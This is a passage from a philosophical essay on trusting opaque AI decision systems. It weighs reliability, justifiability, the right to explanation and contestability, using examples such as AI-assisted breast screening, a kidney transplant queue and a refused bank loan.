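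Durán and Jongsma defended a related view, computational reliabilism, in 2021. They hold that people are justified in believing an AI system's outputs if a reliable process produces them, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could therefore be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without knowing how the system calculated it. Durán and Jongsma say their theory deals with opacity in an unusual way, since "it makes no attempts to solve it".

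They use "reliability" to cover a system's test performance, how developers specified, coded and maintained it, and whether experts think its inputs can indicate the outcome. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable because experts do not think facial structure indicates criminality. Considering expert opinion about the inputs is sensible, but it would not have ruled out the newsgroup classifier. The words of a post are a reasonable guide to its subject, and the fault lay in which words the classifier used.

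Breast screening provides strong evidence that people can benefit from an AI system without having it explained to them. In The Lancet in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and the AI did not lead to more false alarms.

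The percentage could also rise if the AI found cancers that would never have caused harm. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide to what radiologists missed. It was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

A woman deciding whether to accept AI-supported screening can rely on these results without knowing how the software works, but they do not show whether her own scan was read correctly. They apply to her only if her hospital's patients and equipment resemble those in the trial. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a model can perform very well in testing and then fail because the population has changed or the model had learned a misleading pattern.

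Mara's bank would find it harder to produce such evidence. A cancer that radiologists miss often causes symptoms later, so a screening programme can learn about many of its mistakes. If the bank refuses Mara, it never finds out whether she would have repaid. It can count the borrowers who defaulted, but it can't count the creditworthy applicants it refused, and a wrongful refusal is the mistake that would harm Mara.

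### Accurate advice and worse decisions

Buijsman objects that a model's accuracy does not determine how good the final decisions are, because in high-risk settings a person usually decides how to use the model's output. This objection should concern even people who care only about outcomes.

Buijsman cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time on the task and clicked on less. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were less willing to simply follow its advice. This comparison is between two AI systems, so it does not show that recruiters would do better without AI.

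Schemmer and colleagues ran another experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5% of the time without the advice and 53.9% with it, and attributes this result to people keeping their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

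Reluctance to switch cannot fully explain these figures. A review is either deceptive or genuine, so when a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Given their overall accuracy, the disagreements in which the AI was right should have outnumbered those in which the person was right by 30.5 per 100 reviews (86 − 55.5). People who switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have gained about 8.5 percentage points (0.28 × 30.5) and reached 64% accuracy. Either the participants tended to switch in the wrong cases, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall.

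Both experiments support Buijsman's claim that an accurate model can fail to improve decisions, but they do not show that explanations would solve this. Buijsman admits that lists of features and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in studies, and suggests that they failed because they did not help people understand the models. Spatola's study of reasoning puzzles is more encouraging, because people who received only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when its answers got worse.

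A defender of reliability can reply that hospitals and banks should measure the accuracy of people and AI working together. The Swedish trial did this by comparing two ways of running a screening programme, radiologists included. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one that people can explain. The objection therefore holds against a developer who offers only a test score, but not against a hospital with a good trial.

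### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a model they cannot understand if it is justifiable as well as reliable. A model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. People can make that case without knowing how the model works internally, because it depends on normative reasons and not on what caused the model's output. Babic and colleagues think people should generally make the case themselves, since a machine can collect facts about what most people believe but cannot settle which values should come first.

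In the paper's main example, an automated system places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney, and he asks why. Officials could answer by comparing how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health it would bring. They could also insist that race must never count, whatever the consequences.

Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue that seems impossible to defend. The first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. One defence they consider is that a fair lottery decided the order. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw the whole queue would have overwhelming evidence against this defence. Tom knows only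 his own place, so he would have no such evidence.

A pattern across patients may still need investigation before anyone can judge it. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. The hospital could find out by re-examining the patients it refused, without needing an explanation of any model's inner workings.

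Justifying a system does not always justify each of its decisions. Suppose the policy behind Tom's queue is excellent, but a clerk has entered his age as 72 when he is 27. The system is still justifiable, but his place in the queue is wrong. Buijsman draws on the philosopher John Rawls for the idea that a fair procedure justifies individual decisions if officials apply it consistently, even though some of the results will be mistaken. Criminal trials work this way, but courts also hear appeals. A good policy gives Tom some reason to accept his place if the facts about him are right and the model followed the policy in his case.

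Babic and colleagues want individuals to receive justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, and suggest that people could apply for one in less serious cases. This is more than they require for trusting a model. Huang and Grote distinguish justifying a model from contesting a decision. In their account, experts have to justify the model's use for everyone, while contestation concerns one person, who needs information that a layperson can use.

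### Whether people have a right to an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes the best-known moral case for giving people that information. Vredenburgh asks what people are owed morally, whatever the law requires. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not impose too great a burden.

Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning their lives around those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as a welfare office or the labour market. Someone who does not know the rules cannot follow them or show that an official has misapplied them. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*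 is in this position because he never learns what he is charged with.

Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers should state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which is close to what Mara's loan officer did. They should also tell people what generally brings about the result the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans. Vredenburgh does not demand an account of everything that happened inside the model.

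Knowing the general rule an algorithm follows can be enough to expose a mistake in an individual case. The Australian government's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and were entitled to the benefits they claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong, even without an explanation of their own case.

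One objection is that people may need only evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had a case. They would need to hear why employers thought the test was relevant before they could see that it might not be. But the example suggests that a good lawyer can make up for a missing explanation.

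Vredenburgh accepts that explanations can be too simple to be accurate or too complex to use, and that tailoring them to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore proposes describing the rules in general terms and providing free experts, such as caseworkers, to help people use them. For complex models, the general rules may have to come from post hoc explanations. Vredenburgh considers these feasible and inexpensive, which is optimistic given how badly they can describe a model. The right to explanation would rule out an opaque system if no adequate explanation is available and a decision could seriously harm people or deny them something they are entitled to.

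Seth Lazar bases the demand for explanation on the legitimacy of power. According to Taylor (2023) in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Lazar argues that AI strengthens existing relations of power, and that those who authorise that power must be able to check that officials use it legitimately and with proper authority. Opaque systems make this difficult. The demand would remain even if a system produced the best possible outcomes, because a public that cannot check how it is governed is not governing itself. This argument gives citizens a reason to demand explanations of a benefits system even if they never claim benefits. It is harder to apply to Mara's bank, which the public does not authorise in the same way.

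Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They consider a right to have a specific decision explained, a right based on what citizens could reasonably accept, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or a worse way than others of securing what people want from it. They also object that supporters of such a right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

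Vredenburgh can answer the charge of unequal treatment, since the proposed right applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. The claim that explanations are often not the best means is harder to dismiss. Mara's problem is a false figure, which the bank could have found by asking her to check her record. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. They may be rare, but they would be hard to count, because mistakes that only an explanation can reveal tend to go unnoticed without one.

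Taylor also doubts that opaque systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That would help a regulator detect a bank's unfair treatment of one group. But a single wrong entry in Mara's file would barely affect the bank's statistics, so outcomes alone would not reveal it.

### What Mara needs to know

Two papers from 2026 ask what information would let someone contest a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, compare what a decision-maker did with what its own standards required. If the bank's score is an estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay, then

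the bank approves if p̂(x̃) > τ

the bank should approve if p(x) > τ

The applicant's record is x̃, and the truth about the same features is x. The model's estimate is p̂, the correct probability is p, and the threshold is τ, which is 0.50 at Mara's bank. Mara can contest the refusal if p̂(x̃) and p(x) fall on different sides of τ. This can happen because the record is wrong, the model is wrong, or both.

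Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations cannot by themselves establish such a difference. Suppose LIME showed that Mara would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This looks like a mistake, but the model might be wrong about similar applicants and still be right about her. Almost every model makes some errors, so the finding would be a reason to investigate, but not to reverse the decision to refuse her the loan.

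They recommend giving people the data used in the decision and letting them see what the model returns for other values. Mara could then enter her true credit use of 60%. If the model returned 0.57, the bank would have to approve her or admit that it does not trust its own model. If it returned 0.45, the record would still be wrong, but correcting it would not get her the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to know how far equally good models disagree about them. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices that it has no reason to make one way or the other. For one applicant, 35 models say yes and 65 say no. Whichever answer is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so

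chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of 35% and 65%

This is a strong reason for someone to look at the application again but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because the calculation does not show which answer is correct.

The calculation also assumes that the data are right. If all 100 models used the false figure of 85% for Mara, 98 of them might refuse her. The bank would report that almost all its models agree, and Mara might give up, although they all relied on the same mistake. She needs to see her record before she can learn anything from a figure for disagreement.

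An applicant may also have evidence that the model did not use, such as Mara's savings. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it perfectly. But a loan officer will not use it perfectly, and applicants have little reason to send in evidence that counts against them. The bank also has no model that includes savings, so Mara would have to persuade a person that her savings should change the decision.

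Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Like Mara, she might receive a counterfactual that does not reveal the mistake, so they conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm her record.

Counterfactuals are more useful for detecting discrimination, but one is seldom enough. A hiring model might reject a Black woman it would have accepted if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a Black man. To rule out discrimination, she needs to test changes to each characteristic alone and in combination. If each characteristic has two possible values, two characteristics require three tests, and ten require 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1). An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out those that suggest discrimination.

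Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model several questions of their own. The number would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They also want caseworkers to help people choose their questions. Someone like Behm might not think to ask about the personality test.

They set a lower bar for success than Freiesleben and colleagues do. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to prompt a review, but it does not have to prove the decision wrong. This suits someone who has just been refused and has little time or expertise, as long as the reviewer then examines the decision properly.

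None of this would help an applicant refused by the lender that rejects everyone from a particular postcode. The record is correct, every model that follows the rule gives the same result, and no further evidence about the applicant would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. The applicant can contest this refusal only by challenging the rule, and Vredenburgh is right that this requires knowing both the rule and the reasons for it.

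Being able to contest decisions is also a better ground for trust in some fields than in others. Mara knows the bank has refused her and has good reason to object. A woman whose scan wrongly came back clear does not know there is anything to contest, and the delay may have harmed her by the time she finds out. She therefore has to depend much more on the reliability of the screening.

### Decisions that people can explain without the AI

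Buijsman proposes changing what the AI does. Organisations should avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision, leaving people only to check it. They can still use opaque AI if a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

Buijsman gives the example of a system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not diagnose sepsis itself. Doctors then base the diagnosis on test results they understand. In another example, an insurer's AI approves straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can hear the reasons from the person who rejected it.

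Buijsman also cites an earlier Swedish study of breast screening, in which a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently and either could send a woman for further tests. Those tests explain the diagnosis. But if only the AI flagged her scan, nobody can explain her recall without the AI, and a recall can be frightening even when the tests find nothing. Whether the proposal works here depends on whether the recall counts as a decision that needs explaining.

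The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the larger trial by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists used AI while reading the scans. It would be difficult to justify giving up a better detection rate so that radiologists could explain every recall by themselves. Buijsman treats the lack of an explanation as a strong reason to look for another arrangement, but not as an automatic ban.

Mara's bank could copy the insurer by having its model approve applicants who score above 0.50 and a loan officer assess everyone else without seeing the score. The officer could then honestly give Mara the policy as the reason for refusing her, which was impossible when the 400 trees made the decision. But the officer would still see the 85% figure in her file, so the bank would need to let her check her record first.

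Bias in the automatic approvals could also remain after the officer's review. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two areas and are equally likely to repay. The model approves 600 applicants from one area and 400 from the other. The officer then approves half of the rest in each area, which brings the totals to 800 and 700. The officer has treated both groups alike and can explain all 500 refusals. The bank would discover the gap of 100 only by comparing approvals in the two areas.
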